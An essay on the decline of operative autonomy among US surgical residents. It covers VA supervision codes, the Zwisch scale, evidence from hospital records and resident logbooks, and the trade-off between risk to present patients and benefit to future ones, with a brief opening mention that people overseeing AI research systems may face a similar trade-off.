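# Declining operative autonomy of surgical residents, and what close supervision costs in surgery and in AI research

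## How surgeons are trained and what operative autonomy means

A surgical residency is the period of hospital work in which a qualified doctor learns to operate. The doctor in training is a resident, and the fully trained surgeon who supervises the resident and is responsible for the patient is an attending. Operative autonomy is the degree to which the resident performs and directs an operation without the attending's help. Many American surgeons think that residents now get much less of it than residents did a generation ago, and that some graduates are less able surgeons as a result. If they are right, close supervision harms patients whom the resident treats years later, so nobody sees the harm during the supervised operation. People who oversee AI systems that do research may face a similar trade-off.

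### Residency, year by year

General surgery covers gallbladders, hernias, appendixes and bowels, among other things. In the United States, training takes five clinical years after medical school, and hospitals label residents by postgraduate year, from PGY-1 to PGY-5. Since 2003, a national rule has limited residents to an average of 80 working hours a week.

A first-year (PGY-1) resident, or intern, spends most of the time on the wards, admitting patients, writing notes and arranging discharges. In the operating room, the intern mostly assists, opens and closes. In its *Resident Supervision PocketCard* (2012), the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for US veterans, calls for an attending or a more advanced resident to be on site with an intern at all times. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) cites a study in which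 second-year residents spent a median of 28.9 hours a week in the electronic health record, more than residents in any other year. Among the second-year residents, more time in the record was weakly correlated with fewer logged operations.

Residents operate more from the third year onward. By the fifth, the chief resident runs a team, takes juniors through simpler operations and does many of the harder ones. In *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) analysed 862,425 VA operations from July 2004 to September 2019 in which the operating-room nurse had listed a resident as the primary surgeon. PGY-1 residents accounted for 5% of them, PGY-2 for 11%, PGY-3 for 18%, PGY-4 for 17% and PGY-5 for 38%. Doctors in their sixth year or later accounted for the other 11%, since the figures cover every surgical specialty and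 the VA counts fellows as residents.

Graduates may go straight into practice, where nobody is required to supervise them. But according to Lazar and colleagues, 75% to 80% first take a fellowship, a further period of training in a narrower field, partly because graduates doubt that residency gave them the breadth that community practice demands.

British surgeons take longer to train and go through different stages. In orthopaedics, according to *Association between surgeon training grade and the risk of revision*, a new doctor does four general years (F1, F2, ST1 and ST2), passes an examination for membership of the Royal College of Surgeons, and then typically spends six years as a registrar (ST3 to ST8). Registrars may sit the College's fellowship examination after ST6, and must pass it to receive the Certificate of Completion of Training. They usually then do a fellowship before becoming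 consultants, the British term for attendings. Registrars do much of the operating. In *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, they and other residents performed 47.2% of 24,067 operations, some of them unsupervised. How much they do alone depends heavily on the type of operation. In *Operative experience in paediatric orthopaedics in UK trainees*, trainees who finished between 2018 and 2023 had logged a median of 5 planned operations on children as unsupervised, compared with 33 operations on children for injuries.

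### Halsted and graded responsibility

William Stewart Halsted brought to American hospitals the idea that a trainee should take on responsibility in stages and end as the surgeon in charge. He had studied under surgeons in the German-speaking countries and drew on their methods for his program at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, which opened in 1889. Recruits began with an internship of no fixed length, moved up when Halsted judged them ready, and then spent six years as assistant residents and two as house surgeons. The program was a pyramid in which few reached the top. Over Halsted's 33 years at Hopkins there were 55 assistant residents and only 17 residents, according to the biography *Genius on the Edge*. In *The training of the surgeon*, an address at Yale, Halsted (1904) said the aim was to produce "surgeons of the highest type".

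Residents who reached the top did what an attending does now, taking charge of patients and performing operations as the surgeon. Sellers, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Paradigms to facilitate autonomy in resident education*, write of the older apprenticeship in general that residents worked with little oversight. They give no figure, and claims about how much freedom residents once had are hard to check.

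After the Second World War, almost all programs replaced the pyramid with the "rectangular" plan of Edward Churchill at Massachusetts General Hospital, in which residents who start can expect to finish. They kept graded responsibility as a principle. In its abstract, *Halsted is dead*, an article on surgical education, calls graded responsibility the heart of Halsted's system and argues that social and economic changes in medicine have left hospitals unable to offer residents its last stage, the role of the surgeon. That claim is too strong for the VA at least, where residents still performed some operations in 2019 with no attending at the table.

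### One gallbladder removal, four levels of supervision

Removing the gallbladder through small cuts, with a camera, is a core operation of general surgery. The surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas, lifts the gallbladder and clears the tissue around the duct and artery that run into it. This step is dangerous because the main bile duct is close by, and a surgeon who mistakes it for the gallbladder's own duct may cut it. Surgeons therefore look for the "critical view of safety", in which exactly two structures can be seen entering the gallbladder. This check is mandatory at the hospital in *Elective Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Performed by Residents*. Surgeons then clip and cut the duct and artery, peel the gallbladder off the liver and take it out. Clearing the tissue and cutting the duct are the critical portion of the operation.

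Two measures describe how much of an operation a resident does. VA hospitals use a letter code to record where the attending was during each operation. They enter it in the Veterans Affairs Surgical Quality Improvement Program (VASQIP), a database that also holds the patient's outcome at 30 days. The Zwisch scale, named after the thoracic surgeon Joseph Zwischenberger, rates how much guidance the attending gave. *The Language of Progressive Autonomy* (George, 2017) describes its four levels, each of which depends on what the attending did for more than half of the critical portion of the operation.

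Suppose first that the attending operates. The resident makes the first cuts, holds the camera, watches the dissection and closes. The VA code is A, and the Zwisch level is "show and tell" because the attending does most of the critical portion and explains it along the way.

The next code, B, means that the attending has scrubbed (washed, gowned and able to take part) and is directly involved, but the resident performs major portions of the operation. The kind of help the attending gives can vary greatly from day to day. In a gallbladder removal, for example, an attending gives "active help" by pulling the gallbladder into position, pointing out the duct and naming each next step. In "passive help", the resident sets up the steps and the attending follows, like a capable first assistant.

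In code C, the attending is in the room but not scrubbed, and directs the resident while someone else assists. An attending who wants to take over has to scrub first, a delay that matters if the patient is bleeding. In code D, the attending is elsewhere in the operating suite and comes when the resident asks. Both codes usually correspond to the top Zwisch level, "supervision only", at which the attending offers no unsolicited advice for most of the critical portion. A resident at that level can manage with a less experienced assistant, recovers from most errors and knows when to call for help.

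| What happens during the gallbladder removal | VA code | Usual Zwisch level |
|---|---|---|
| Attending operates, resident assists | A | Show and tell |
| Resident operates, scrubbed attending leads | B | Active help |
| Resident operates, scrubbed attending follows | B | Passive help |
| Resident operates, scrubbed attending stays silent | B | Supervision only |
| Resident operates, attending in the room, not scrubbed | C | Supervision only, unless the attending directs by voice |
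| Resident operates, attending elsewhere in the suite | D | Supervision only |

Two more codes cover emergencies in which the team has contacted an attending who is not yet there (E) and minor bedside procedures that are done in an operating room instead (F). The scale once included a lower level of supervision, now retired, at which the attending could be outside the operating suite if he or she was in the building or on the VA campus. That level appears in the code list published by WorldVistA, a group that works on an open version of the VA's hospital software.

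### Where the two measures disagree

The main problem is that code B covers most operations without distinguishing how much the attending helped. In the VA records studied by Kashner and colleagues, 81% of operations were code B, 14% code C, 1% code D and 4% code A. Code B includes both residents whom the attending steered through every step and residents who worked under a silent attending. Researchers who use the Zwisch scale count its "passive help" and "supervision only" levels as "meaningful autonomy". Many code B operations meet that standard, but studies that look only at whether the attending scrubbed count none of them as autonomous. If attendings began to scrub more often and otherwise behaved as before, VA records would show a fall in autonomy where the Zwisch scale showed little or none.

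The code can also overstate the resident's autonomy. If an attending stands unscrubbed behind the resident and talks through each cut, the operation is coded C, although the resident is deciding very little. If a resident does most of a long operation and the attending takes over for the ten minutes around the bile duct, a hospital could reasonably code it as B, but on the Zwisch scale it is show and tell.

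Sellers and colleagues describe a rotation in which chief residents began operations without the attending, helped by a junior resident, and the attending supervised only the critical portion. Those first minutes without the attending may well have been the most instructive of the day, but they would not have raised a chief's Zwisch rating, which is based on the critical portion.

The term "primary surgeon" can also mislead. In 34,218 of the operations that Kashner and colleagues studied, the nurse listed a resident as primary surgeon, but the supervision code was the one for an attending doing the operation. Either the coding is imprecise or the primary surgeon is not always the person who does most of the cutting. Other VA researchers use "resident-primary" only for operations in which the attending supervised without scrubbing (codes C and D). The records that Kashner and colleagues studied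 include 128,428 such operations, or 15%.

Each measure has its advantages. A busy nurse can accurately record whether someone scrubbed, and the VA has recorded this for hundreds of thousands of operations. The Zwisch level is closer to what surgeons mean by autonomy, but it is a judgment, and attendings and residents often judge the same operation differently. Surgical educators call this difference the "autonomy gap".

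### What autonomy is not

Introducing an issue of its *Bulletin* on autonomy, the American College of Surgeons (2018) wrote that "autonomy does not imply a lack of supervision" and that a resident can have a great deal of both at once. For example, a resident may operate while the attending stands at the table and stays silent. The College wants room for a "safe struggle", in which the resident works through a difficulty while someone who could fix it watches.

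The attending's responsibility does not shrink as the resident gains freedom. The VA holds the attending responsible for all care in which residents take part, at every supervision code, and requires the attending to assess each patient before the operation except in emergencies. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Supervision Policy* (2019) likewise leaves ultimate responsibility with the attending, who delegates according to the resident's training and experience. The attending can let the resident perform the operation and make decisions, and can take back both tasks.

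Autonomy is also different from the number of operations in a resident's logbook. Two residents may each have removed a hundred gallbladders, one by following instructions and the other by choosing the steps. US training programs still set minimum numbers of operations because counts are easy to collect. In *Relationship of procedural numbers with meaningful procedural autonomy in general surgery residents*, Stride, George and colleagues tested operation counts against Zwisch ratings. They arrived at targets of 52 operations for gallbladder removal, 42 for open repair of a groin hernia, and 60 for removal of part of the colon. But these targets were imprecise, or higher than many residents will reach in five years, and the researchers concluded that counts generally do not predict competence and should not be used to decide who is ready to practise alone.

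Many US programs collect Zwisch ratings through a smartphone app. *Reliability test of a smartphone-based measurement tool* explains that the attending answers separate questions about the guidance given and the resident's performance, which is rated on a five-step scale from "unprepared" to "exceptional". The fourth step, "practice ready", means that the resident could do the operation safely without supervision. A practice-ready resident can still get little autonomy if the attending is cautious or in a hurry.

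### Three claims

Surgeons who worry about declining autonomy often describe its causes and effects as a single chain. *Comparison of Outcomes of Abdominal Wall Reconstruction*, for example, describes in its introduction how new rules lead to more supervision and less autonomy, and then to residents whom fellowship directors find undertrained. This account combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

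One claim is that autonomy fell, meaning that residents perform and direct less of their operations than earlier residents did. The American College of Surgeons' *The autonomy crisis* (2018) bases this claim on national surveys. Hospital records can test it more directly, though they are limited to what a supervision code captures.

Another is that today's graduates are less capable than earlier ones. This could be false even if autonomy fell a long way, since simulators and better teaching may have made up for the loss. Graduates could also be less capable for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Residents must now learn camera-based, robotic and endoscopic techniques that their teachers did not have to fit into the same years of training, and some operations that residents used to practise on have been replaced by non-surgical treatment.

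The remaining claim, that graduates are less capable *because* they had less autonomy, is the hardest to establish. Lazar and colleagues report that a large study by the American Board of Surgery found both limited autonomy and graduates who were not fully ready, but that the researchers could only speculate that one had led to the other. Attendings give more autonomy to residents who are already good, so residents with little autonomy would look weaker at graduation even if autonomy had not made the others any better.

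## The theory: present patients, future patients and learning by doing

An attending who takes over from a struggling resident protects the patient on the table. George, Dunnington and DaRosa argued in *Trainee Autonomy and Patient Safety* (2018) that limiting residents' autonomy may put future patients at risk, because residents then graduate with gaps in skill and experience. If so, some autonomy is safer for patients as a whole than none. The American College of Surgeons endorsed this way of weighing present against future patients, but the argument is a hypothesis, and most of its parts still need testing.

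### A curve with its low point in the middle

As a resident's autonomy increases from none to complete, the risk to present patients rises, since residents make mistakes that attendings would have prevented. The risk to future patients falls, since residents who have had more autonomy become better surgeons. The total risk falls at first and then rises, roughly in a U shape. The American College of Surgeons describes the resulting relation between autonomy and safety as nonlinear.

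Let P(a) be the expected complications among present patients when residents have autonomy a, and F(a) the expected complications among the patients they treat after graduating. The total, P + F, is U-shaped only if it falls as autonomy first rises from zero, which requires F to drop faster than P climbs, or −F′(0) > P′(0). The first few operations that attendings hand over must therefore prevent more complications among future patients than they cause among present ones. This is plausible, because attendings would hand over the easiest operations first and the added risk would be small. But the condition doesn't show where the total is lowest. Hospitals already give residents some autonomy, so in practice they need to know whether they now give more or less than the amount that minimizes the total.

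Too much autonomy could also harm future patients. According to *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment*, trainees given too much autonomy can feel abandoned and make worse decisions, and those supervised too closely can feel distrusted and keep their concerns to themselves.

### Why autonomy might make better surgeons

Residents who only follow instructions miss out on practice in making decisions. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lawrence Smith, MD* (2012), an interview on a US government patient-safety website, Smith, a medical-school dean and former residency director, compared two phone calls from a resident with a new patient. In the first, the resident gives a thin history and asks the attending what to do. In the second, the resident has already made a judgment and started treatment, and asks whether the attending agrees. Smith thought that residents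 who only ever make the first kind of call are unlikely to become competent. But that call is quicker, since he estimated that it takes an attending one minute to give the answer and fifteen to ask what the resident thinks.

Practice without correction can also teach bad habits. Smith recalled that when seniors rarely checked residents' decisions, the good residents thrived and the weak ones copied odd ways of treating patients from whoever was a level above them.

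This mechanism would look doubtful if residents who chose the steps themselves and residents who followed instructions did the same number of operations and later made equally good decisions on unfamiliar cases. *Allowing failure so trainees can thrive* (Atkinson and Smink, 2020) describes a small trial that partly tests this. LeCompte and colleagues taught 14 medical students to join blood vessels, half of them under total supervision and half by seeing one, doing one and teaching one. The two groups had similar technical skill, but the autonomy group worked faster, which LeCompte and colleagues took as a sign of superior mastery. The sample is small for that conclusion, and teaching may have helped the autonomy group. The trial also tested technical skill much more than judgment.

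Residents may also need practice in recovering from their own mistakes. In a study that Atkinson and Smink discuss, Klasen and colleagues interviewed 19 clinical supervisors in Switzerland and Canada who sometimes let trainees make mistakes so that they would learn. The supervisors gave 79 examples, including technical, diagnostic and communication errors. They generally let an error happen if they thought they could rescue the situation and the risk to the patient was small. Atkinson and Smink argue that every doctor eventually makes a mistake, and that a first mistake is safer beside a supervisor than in the first months of independent practice.

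The interviews show that some supervisors believe this, but not that their trainees learned the lesson. Atkinson and Smink concede that a trainee may remember the humiliation better than how to fix the mistake, and they want supervisors to ask afterwards what the trainee learned. A good test would be the death rate among patients who have had a complication, since it depends partly on how the surgeon responds. If this rate were the same for graduates who had a lot of autonomy in training as for similar graduates who had little, practice in recovering from errors would probably not be worth much.

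Another proposed mechanism is confidence. In 1977 the psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term self-efficacy for people's belief that they can carry out a particular task. He argued that this belief affects whether they attempt the task, how hard they try and how long they persist when it gets difficult. It can come from their own successes, from watching similar people succeed, from encouragement, or from bodily states such as a racing heart. Bandura thought that people's own successes matter most, but matter less when they credit them to outside help. A resident who removes a gallbladder while the attending points out the duct may reasonably credit the attending. After graduating, the resident may have the skill but hesitate to operate, or send patients elsewhere.

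Self-efficacy can be mistaken, and an overconfident surgeon may attempt an operation that a more doubtful colleague would rightly refer. Able residents tend both to get more autonomy and to feel more confident, so surveys that find the two together are weak evidence that autonomy causes confidence. This mechanism would fail if autonomy raised residents' confidence without improving how they operated or which operations they took on, or if residents who had help throughout became just as confident.

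Finally, autonomy lets the supervisor find out what the resident can do without help. Smith told PSNet about a newly trained gynaecologist whose new hospital asked the chairman of his old department to confirm that he could operate. The chairman refused, writing that no resident there had operated independently for ten years, so nobody knew whether any of the graduates could do it safely. Smith's hospital watched the new doctor closely and soon found that he was quite competent.

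This mechanism can work even if autonomy doesn't improve anyone's skill. It protects future patients only if somebody acts on what the attending sees, for example by giving a weak resident another six months of training. It would fail if ratings from fully guided operations predicted a graduate's independent performance as well as ratings from autonomous ones, or if programs graduated nearly everyone regardless of what the attendings saw.

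### An illustrative calculation

How large would the benefit to future patients have to be? The figures here for autonomous cases, added risk and career length are illustrative and do not come from a study.

Suppose a resident performs 150 operations with autonomy, and each has a complication risk one percentage point higher than it would have under close guidance. The expected harm is 150 × 0.01, or 1.5 extra complications among present patients. Suppose the resident then performs 7,500 operations over a career. To make up for the 1.5 complications, the autonomy has to lower the graduate's complication rate by 1.5 ÷ 7,500, or 0.02 percentage points. That is one fewer complication in every 5,000 operations, which almost any real improvement in skill would achieve.

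Now suppose the improvement lasts only for the graduate's first 600 operations, because by then a colleague who had less autonomy has caught up. The break-even gain becomes 1.5 ÷ 600, or 0.25 percentage points. In general, if n autonomous cases each add a risk c, and the improvement lasts for N later operations, the break-even gain is nc/N. If the improvement shrinks steadily to zero over those N operations, it has to start at twice that size.

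The table extends the example. For the time in practice, it uses 398 procedures a year, the average for American general surgeons in 1995–97 according to *Work loads and practice patterns of general surgeons in the United States* (1999). The last column gives the number of operations researchers would need in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the break-even gain, if 10% of operations normally lead to a complication.

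| Later operations that benefit | Time in practice | Break-even gain (percentage points) | Operations needed per group to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4 to 5 months | 1.00 | About 14,000 |
| 600 | 18 months | 0.25 | About 225,000 |
| 3,000 | 7.5 years | 0.05 | About 5.6 million |
| 7,500 | 19 years | 0.02 | About 35 million |

The last column affects how the research should be interpreted. If autonomy worsened present patients' outcomes by one percentage point per operation, researchers could detect the harm with about 15,000 operations in each group, and the VA alone has recorded far more than that. They could never detect a career-long benefit of 0.02 points, although it would be enough to offset the harm. So a study that finds no difference between the patients of high-autonomy and low-autonomy graduates can rule out a large benefit, but not a small one that would still justify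 the autonomy.

Few researchers have studied how doctors' training affects their future patients. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (2012) found only one study that linked where doctors trained to those patients' outcomes. Halpern and Detsky (2014), in *Graded autonomy in medical education*, criticised regulators for setting supervision rules without good evidence and called for studies that follow graduates' future patients.

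One percentage point per case may also overstate the harm. In *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes*, 803 heart operations that senior residents led autonomously had similar complications and survival to matched operations led by consultants. If the true figure is a tenth of a point, every break-even gain in the table would be a tenth as large.

### How long a head start lasts

The most useful evidence on how long doctors keep improving with practice comes from heart-attack treatment in Sweden. *Learning-by-Doing and Productivity Growth among High-Skilled Workers* (Lundborg, James and colleagues, 2021) followed cardiologists from their first procedure to open a blocked artery with a balloon. It focused on nights, weekends and holidays, when only one cardiologist was on duty and hospitals could not send the hard cases to more experienced ones. The cardiologists became 21% faster over their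 first 1,000 procedures, learning fastest during the first 600, and then stopped improving.

Patients stopped benefiting much sooner. The risk that a high-risk patient would die or have another heart attack within a year fell by 40% over a cardiologist's first 150 procedures. It fell no further after that, and lower-risk patients showed no gain. If surgery is similar, a graduate who had little autonomy might catch up within 150 operations, and the break-even gain would be one percentage point.

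Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2013), in *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill*, tracked 1,864 new obstetricians in New York and Florida through about two million deliveries. The quarter of obstetricians with the fewest complications in their first year of practice were still doing better 15 years later than the quarter with the most, although the gap had narrowed. This doesn't show that a head start from residency lasts 15 years, because a good first year may also reflect natural ability or a good hospital, and most of the obstetricians stayed at the hospital where they started. Once Epstein and colleagues allowed for that first hospital, it accounted for 58% to 76% of the variation that they could explain, and first-year skill for only 2% to 11%.

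The Swedish results are the better guide because they isolate learning, but they probably understate how long a surgeon's head start would last. The cardiologists repeated one procedure and took about a year to do it 150 times. A general surgeon performs dozens of kinds of operation, and would need 15 years to do 150 of one that comes up ten times a year. Lundborg and colleagues also found that recent experience improved manual skill more than older experience did, but that older experience helped decision-making as much as recent experience. If the same holds in surgery, what residents learn from making decisions should last longer than the dexterity they gain.

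### Other ways to learn

Surgeons keep learning after residency, so what they have learned by graduation matters less. The obstetricians in Epstein and colleagues' study improved by 0.18 percentage points a year on average. At that pace, a graduate would make up a deficit of 0.25 points in about 17 months. Catching up can take longer in harder operations. In *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons' Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*, Weininger, Mori and colleagues (2020) found that New York heart surgeons with less than ten years in practice had higher patient death rates than more senior surgeons in valve surgery, but similar rates in bypass surgery.

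The reply is that graduates also learn on patients, and may have nobody there to step in. This is a good argument for surgeons who work alone, as 45% of the general surgeons in the 1995–97 survey did, but a weaker one for those who join experienced partners. Lundborg and colleagues found that cardiologists learned faster if they had worked with more experienced colleagues, so a hospital could make up for some of the missed training by pairing its new surgeons with senior ones.

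Simulation and coaching might replace some autonomy without putting anyone at risk. Salna, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing changes if nothing changes*, ask why surgeons don't rehearse repeatedly before they perform and have coaches throughout their careers, as musicians and basketball players do. Trainees interviewed for *Residents' perceptions of simulation as a clinical learning approach* valued simulators because they could ask questions and make mistakes without losing a patient's trust.

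A simulator only has to replace the operations that add risk, so the College's reply that nothing substitutes for hands-on operating is too sweeping. Simulators can plausibly teach camera handling, stitching and how to respond to standard emergencies. They are less likely to teach a resident to bear responsibility for a real patient. Smith said that doctors who never feel that "the buck stops with you" do not become competent to practise independently, but offered no evidence beyond long experience of training residents. A trial could settle much of this by giving some residents extra simulation in place of autonomous cases and comparing their first years in practice with those of other residents.

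Some doctors doubt that there is a trade-off. An article on Oxford University Press's OUPblog argues that effective supervision is the key to protecting both present and future patients. *The do's, don't and don't knows of supporting transition*, guidelines on the move to independent practice, also says that safety and learning are compatible if supervision is adequate. These views fit the theory better than they seem to, because in the "safe struggle" that the College recommends, the attending can prevent most serious harm while the resident still gets the practice. The conflict is greatest when attendings can protect the patient only by making the decisions themselves, or when they step in for other reasons, such as saving time.

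### Who bears the risk

Even if autonomy prevents more complications than it causes, present patients suffer the 1.5 extra complications while future patients benefit. The present patients came to the hospital for their own treatment, and most never agreed to take a risk for a stranger's sake. Adding up complications across both groups leaves this out. The burden has also fallen more heavily on poor patients, because teaching hospitals have long relied on them and they had few other places to go.

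Some patients object and ask that no trainees take part in their care. The American College of Surgeons (2018) answers that these patients may not realise that supervisors let residents act independently only after the residents have shown competence. This answer addresses the size of the risk, but it would not satisfy a patient who understands that the risk is small and still does not want to take it.

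A better reply is that today's patients benefit from surgeons who learned on earlier patients, so it is fair to ask them to help train surgeons for future patients. Smith accepted that any patient has the right to refuse, but warned that a society that stopped training doctors would soon be in "an awful mess". If many patients refuse, though, the risk falls on those who don't know they can. The College wants hospitals to be open with patients about residents' autonomy and never to have two standards of care.

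Many patients might agree to have residents involved if surgeons asked them. The College cites a survey by Kempenich and colleagues in which members of the public were more willing than surgeons and hospital administrators had expected. But their consent would mean little unless the surgeon explained how much the resident would do, what the added risk is thought to be, and that nobody has yet measured how much future patients gain.

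## Hospital records of who performed the operation

The VA's records are the most direct way for researchers to check whether residents' autonomy has fallen. According to *Why Not This Case?*, the operating-room nurse enters the supervision code at the time of surgery, so the entry doesn't depend on a surgeon's memory.

### Hernias, gallbladders and amputations

*General surgical resident operative autonomy vs patient outcomes* (Kunac, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) covers general and vascular surgery at the VA from July 2004 to September 2019. It sorts operations into those the attending performed, those a resident performed with the attending scrubbed, and resident-primary operations, in which the attending did not scrub.

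At VA teaching hospitals, the share of operations that residents performed without a scrubbed attending fell from 15% in 2004 to 5% in 2019. The share they performed with a scrubbed attending fell from 68% to 63%, and the share that attendings performed rose from 17% to 32%.

These percentages describe routine surgery. Kunac and colleagues selected the five groups of procedures that residents most often performed without a scrubbed attending, which made up 73% of all resident-primary operations. Within those groups, 55% of the resident-primary operations were hernia repairs, 18% gallbladder removals, 17% leg amputations, 7% appendix removals and 3% open operations on the colon. This selection makes the comparison over time fairer, because if every operation had been included, a drift towards harder ones could have lowered the resident-primary share even if attendings treated each kind of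 operation exactly as before. But it also makes autonomy look more common than it was. Among all 698,391 general and vascular operations in the database, 38,483, or 6%, were resident-primary.

Residents were the operating surgeon, with or without a scrubbed attending, in 83% of these operations in 2004 and in 68% in 2019. Only operations that attendings performed themselves became more common. Operations by a resident with a scrubbed attending became slightly less common, whereas they should have become more common if attendings had merely begun to scrub more often.

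Some of that loss may have occurred because residents were absent. The attending-performed group includes operations with no resident present, and VA records for at least one procedure suggest that residents are now absent more often. They took part in 80.6% of the VA's operations to remove the voice box between 2001 and 2011, but in 68.3% between 2012 and 2021. Residents lose practice whether they are absent or the attending takes over, but a hospital would need a different remedy for each.

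Coding habits may also have changed. Whether the attending or the resident did most of an operation is partly a matter of judgment, and Kashner and colleagues found thousands of VA cases in which the nurse's two entries disagreed about it. If nurses gradually became more willing to enter code A, that could explain some of the rise from 17% to 32%. The fall from 15% to 5% is harder to explain this way, because anyone in the room can see whether the attending has scrubbed.

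The number of resident-primary operations fell too, so growth in total operations cannot fully explain the drop in their share. Across all specialties at the VA, residents performed 58,249 such operations from 2004 to 2008 and 35,352 from 2014 to 2019. The total number of operations on teaching services was only 9% higher in the later years.

### Emergencies, urology and chest surgery

Attendings at the VA gave residents slightly more freedom in emergencies than in planned surgery, even though emergency patients are often sicker and there is less time to plan. *Declining surgical resident operative autonomy in acute care surgical cases* (Anjaria, Oliver and Kunac, 2022) compared 61,275 emergency operations with 605,146 planned ones. Between 2004 and 2019, the resident-primary share fell from 9.9% to 4.1% for emergencies and from 8.9% to 2.9% for planned operations. Appendix removals, amputations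 and gallbladder removals were again the most common resident-primary cases.

Urology residents started with far more autonomy than general surgery residents and kept more of it. UroToday's *AUA 2022* (2022), a summary of a conference talk, reports that the share of operations residents performed without a scrubbed attending fell from 31.3% to 18.6% over the same 15 years. Unlike in general surgery, the lost share went to operations by a resident with a scrubbed attending, which rose from 33.4% to 46.7%. Residents were the operating surgeon in about 65% of cases in both 2004 and 2019, and the attendings' share barely changed. Attendings may merely have begun to scrub more often, and how much autonomy urology residents lost depends on what the attendings did once they had scrubbed.

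A later analysis of the same database covered only the most common urology procedures, and the share fell from 44.4% to 25.1%, a relative fall of about 43%. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* (Khosla, Keenan and Raman, 2025), a review, quotes a similar fall of 44%. In chest surgery, residents had very little autonomy to begin with. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) cites VA figures of 3.7% in 2004 and 0.5% in 2019.

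| VA operations | Resident-primary share, 2004 | Share, 2019 | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common general and vascular procedures | 15% | 5% | 67% |
| Emergency surgery | 9.9% | 4.1% | 59% |
| Planned surgery | 8.9% | 2.9% | 67% |
| Urology, all operations | 31.3% | 18.6% | 41% |
| Urology, most common procedures | 44.4% | 25.1% | 43% |
| Chest surgery | 3.7% | 0.5% | 86% |

The starting share ranges from under 4% to over 44%, depending on which operations the researchers counted, so "15% to 5%" is not the overall rate of autonomy in American surgery, or even at the VA. The proportional falls are easier to compare, and all are large.

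### More residents, fewer operations

Hospitals with more residents give them more autonomy. Anjaria, Kunac and Oliver (2022), in *General surgery resident complement and operative autonomy*, grouped 92 VA hospitals by how many general surgery residents each had funding for. In hospitals with four or fewer, 2.1% of general surgery operations were resident-primary, compared with 6.8% in the middle group and 9.9% in hospitals with seven or more. Between 2004 and 2019, the share fell in all three groups, by about 80% in the hospitals with the fewest residents and 65% in those with the most.

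The most likely explanation is that a surgeon needs an assistant. If two residents are free, one can operate and the other can assist while the attending watches. If there is only one, the attending has to scrub in to hold the camera or pull tissue aside, however capable the resident is. But hospitals with many residents may also differ in other ways, such as having more senior residents. The researchers also classified each hospital by its funding in 2017–18 alone, so they could not see what happened when a hospital gained or lost residents.

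The COVID-19 pandemic came closer to testing this, because hospitals had far fewer operations for about the same number of residents. Operations at VA teaching hospitals fell from 20,457 in the period just before the pandemic to 11,035 at its peak, while the resident-primary share rose from 6.5% to 7.6%. The share gradually fell again as planned surgery resumed. However, urgent operations such as gallbladder removals also grew from 18.8% to 27.5% of the resident-primary cases in general surgery, so the change in the mix of cases may also have contributed to the rise.

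The pandemic figures are also some evidence that the long decline is real. The resident-primary share rose within months when conditions in the operating room changed, and fell again when they returned to normal, as one would expect if nurses were recording real changes in who performed the operation. But the higher share did not mean more practice, since these percentages imply that resident-primary operations fell from about 1,330 before the pandemic to about 840 at its peak.

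These VA figures end in September 2021, and the longer series end two years earlier, so they don't show whether residents' autonomy at the VA has since recovered or fallen further.

### Logbooks from the rest of the country

VASQIP excludes the private and university hospitals where residents do much of their training, and most VA patients are older men. The analyses also begin in 2004, a year after the 80-hour work week limit took effect, so they can't show how much autonomy residents had in the 1990s or whether it was already falling.

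Residents' own logbooks cover more hospitals and go back further. Every resident in the United States reports operations to the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits training programs. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) Surgery Resident Operative Logs* (Drake, Aarabi and colleagues, 2017) analysed the logs of 24,432 general surgery residents who graduated between 1990 and 2013. The last four classes before the 80-hour limit averaged 949 major operations per resident. The average dipped during the changeover, but the first four classes that trained entirely under the limit averaged 946.

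The mix of operations changed more than the total number. Abdominal operations grew from 22% of residents' experience in the early 1990s to 31% by 2013. Operations for injuries fell from 73 per resident to 39 before the limit came in, and to 29 by the end of the period. Open repairs of a swollen abdominal aorta fell from about ten per resident in the mid-1990s to fewer than two for those who graduated around 2013.

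Small shifts in these totals may mean little, because the ACGME has changed what residents can count. A coding change artificially lowered the totals in 2001–02, and from 2011–12 two residents could claim credit for different parts of the same case. Kearse, Zeineddin and colleagues found in *A 20-year review of surgical training case logs* that residents graduated with 10.7% more cases in 2019 than in 1999, and some of that increase may come from the new rule. Still, American residents clearly did not stop operating. Drake and colleagues concluded that if graduates have become less competent, the number of operations is not the reason, and they listed reduced autonomy among other possible reasons.

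That result is somewhat at odds with the VA's, where residents were the operating surgeon in a shrinking share of cases. Residents may have made up the difference at other hospitals, or the loss may be specific to the VA. Or residents may log themselves as the surgeon in cases that a VA nurse would credit to the attending.

A logbook shows the role that the resident claimed, but not whether the attending scrubbed. One role is teaching assistant, in which a senior resident leads a junior through the case, much as an attending would. Under UCSF's *General Surgery Operative Log Guidelines*, the senior can claim this role while another resident takes credit for the same operation. Teaching-assistant cases fell from 7.4% of general surgery residents' operations in 1990 to 3.5% in 2018. This decline is the best sign that residents were already losing responsibility before the VA series begins.

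Most of that fall had happened by about 2008, and the number has risen since. In *See One, Do One, Teach One*, Sohail, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that the median graduate logged 22 teaching-assistant cases in 2007 and 38 in 2023, with a peak of 43 in 2016–17. The number of operations that residents logged as chief also rose, from 229 to 274. Sohail and colleagues interpret these increases as a sign of improving autonomy, although the resident-primary share at the VA fell by two thirds over the same years.

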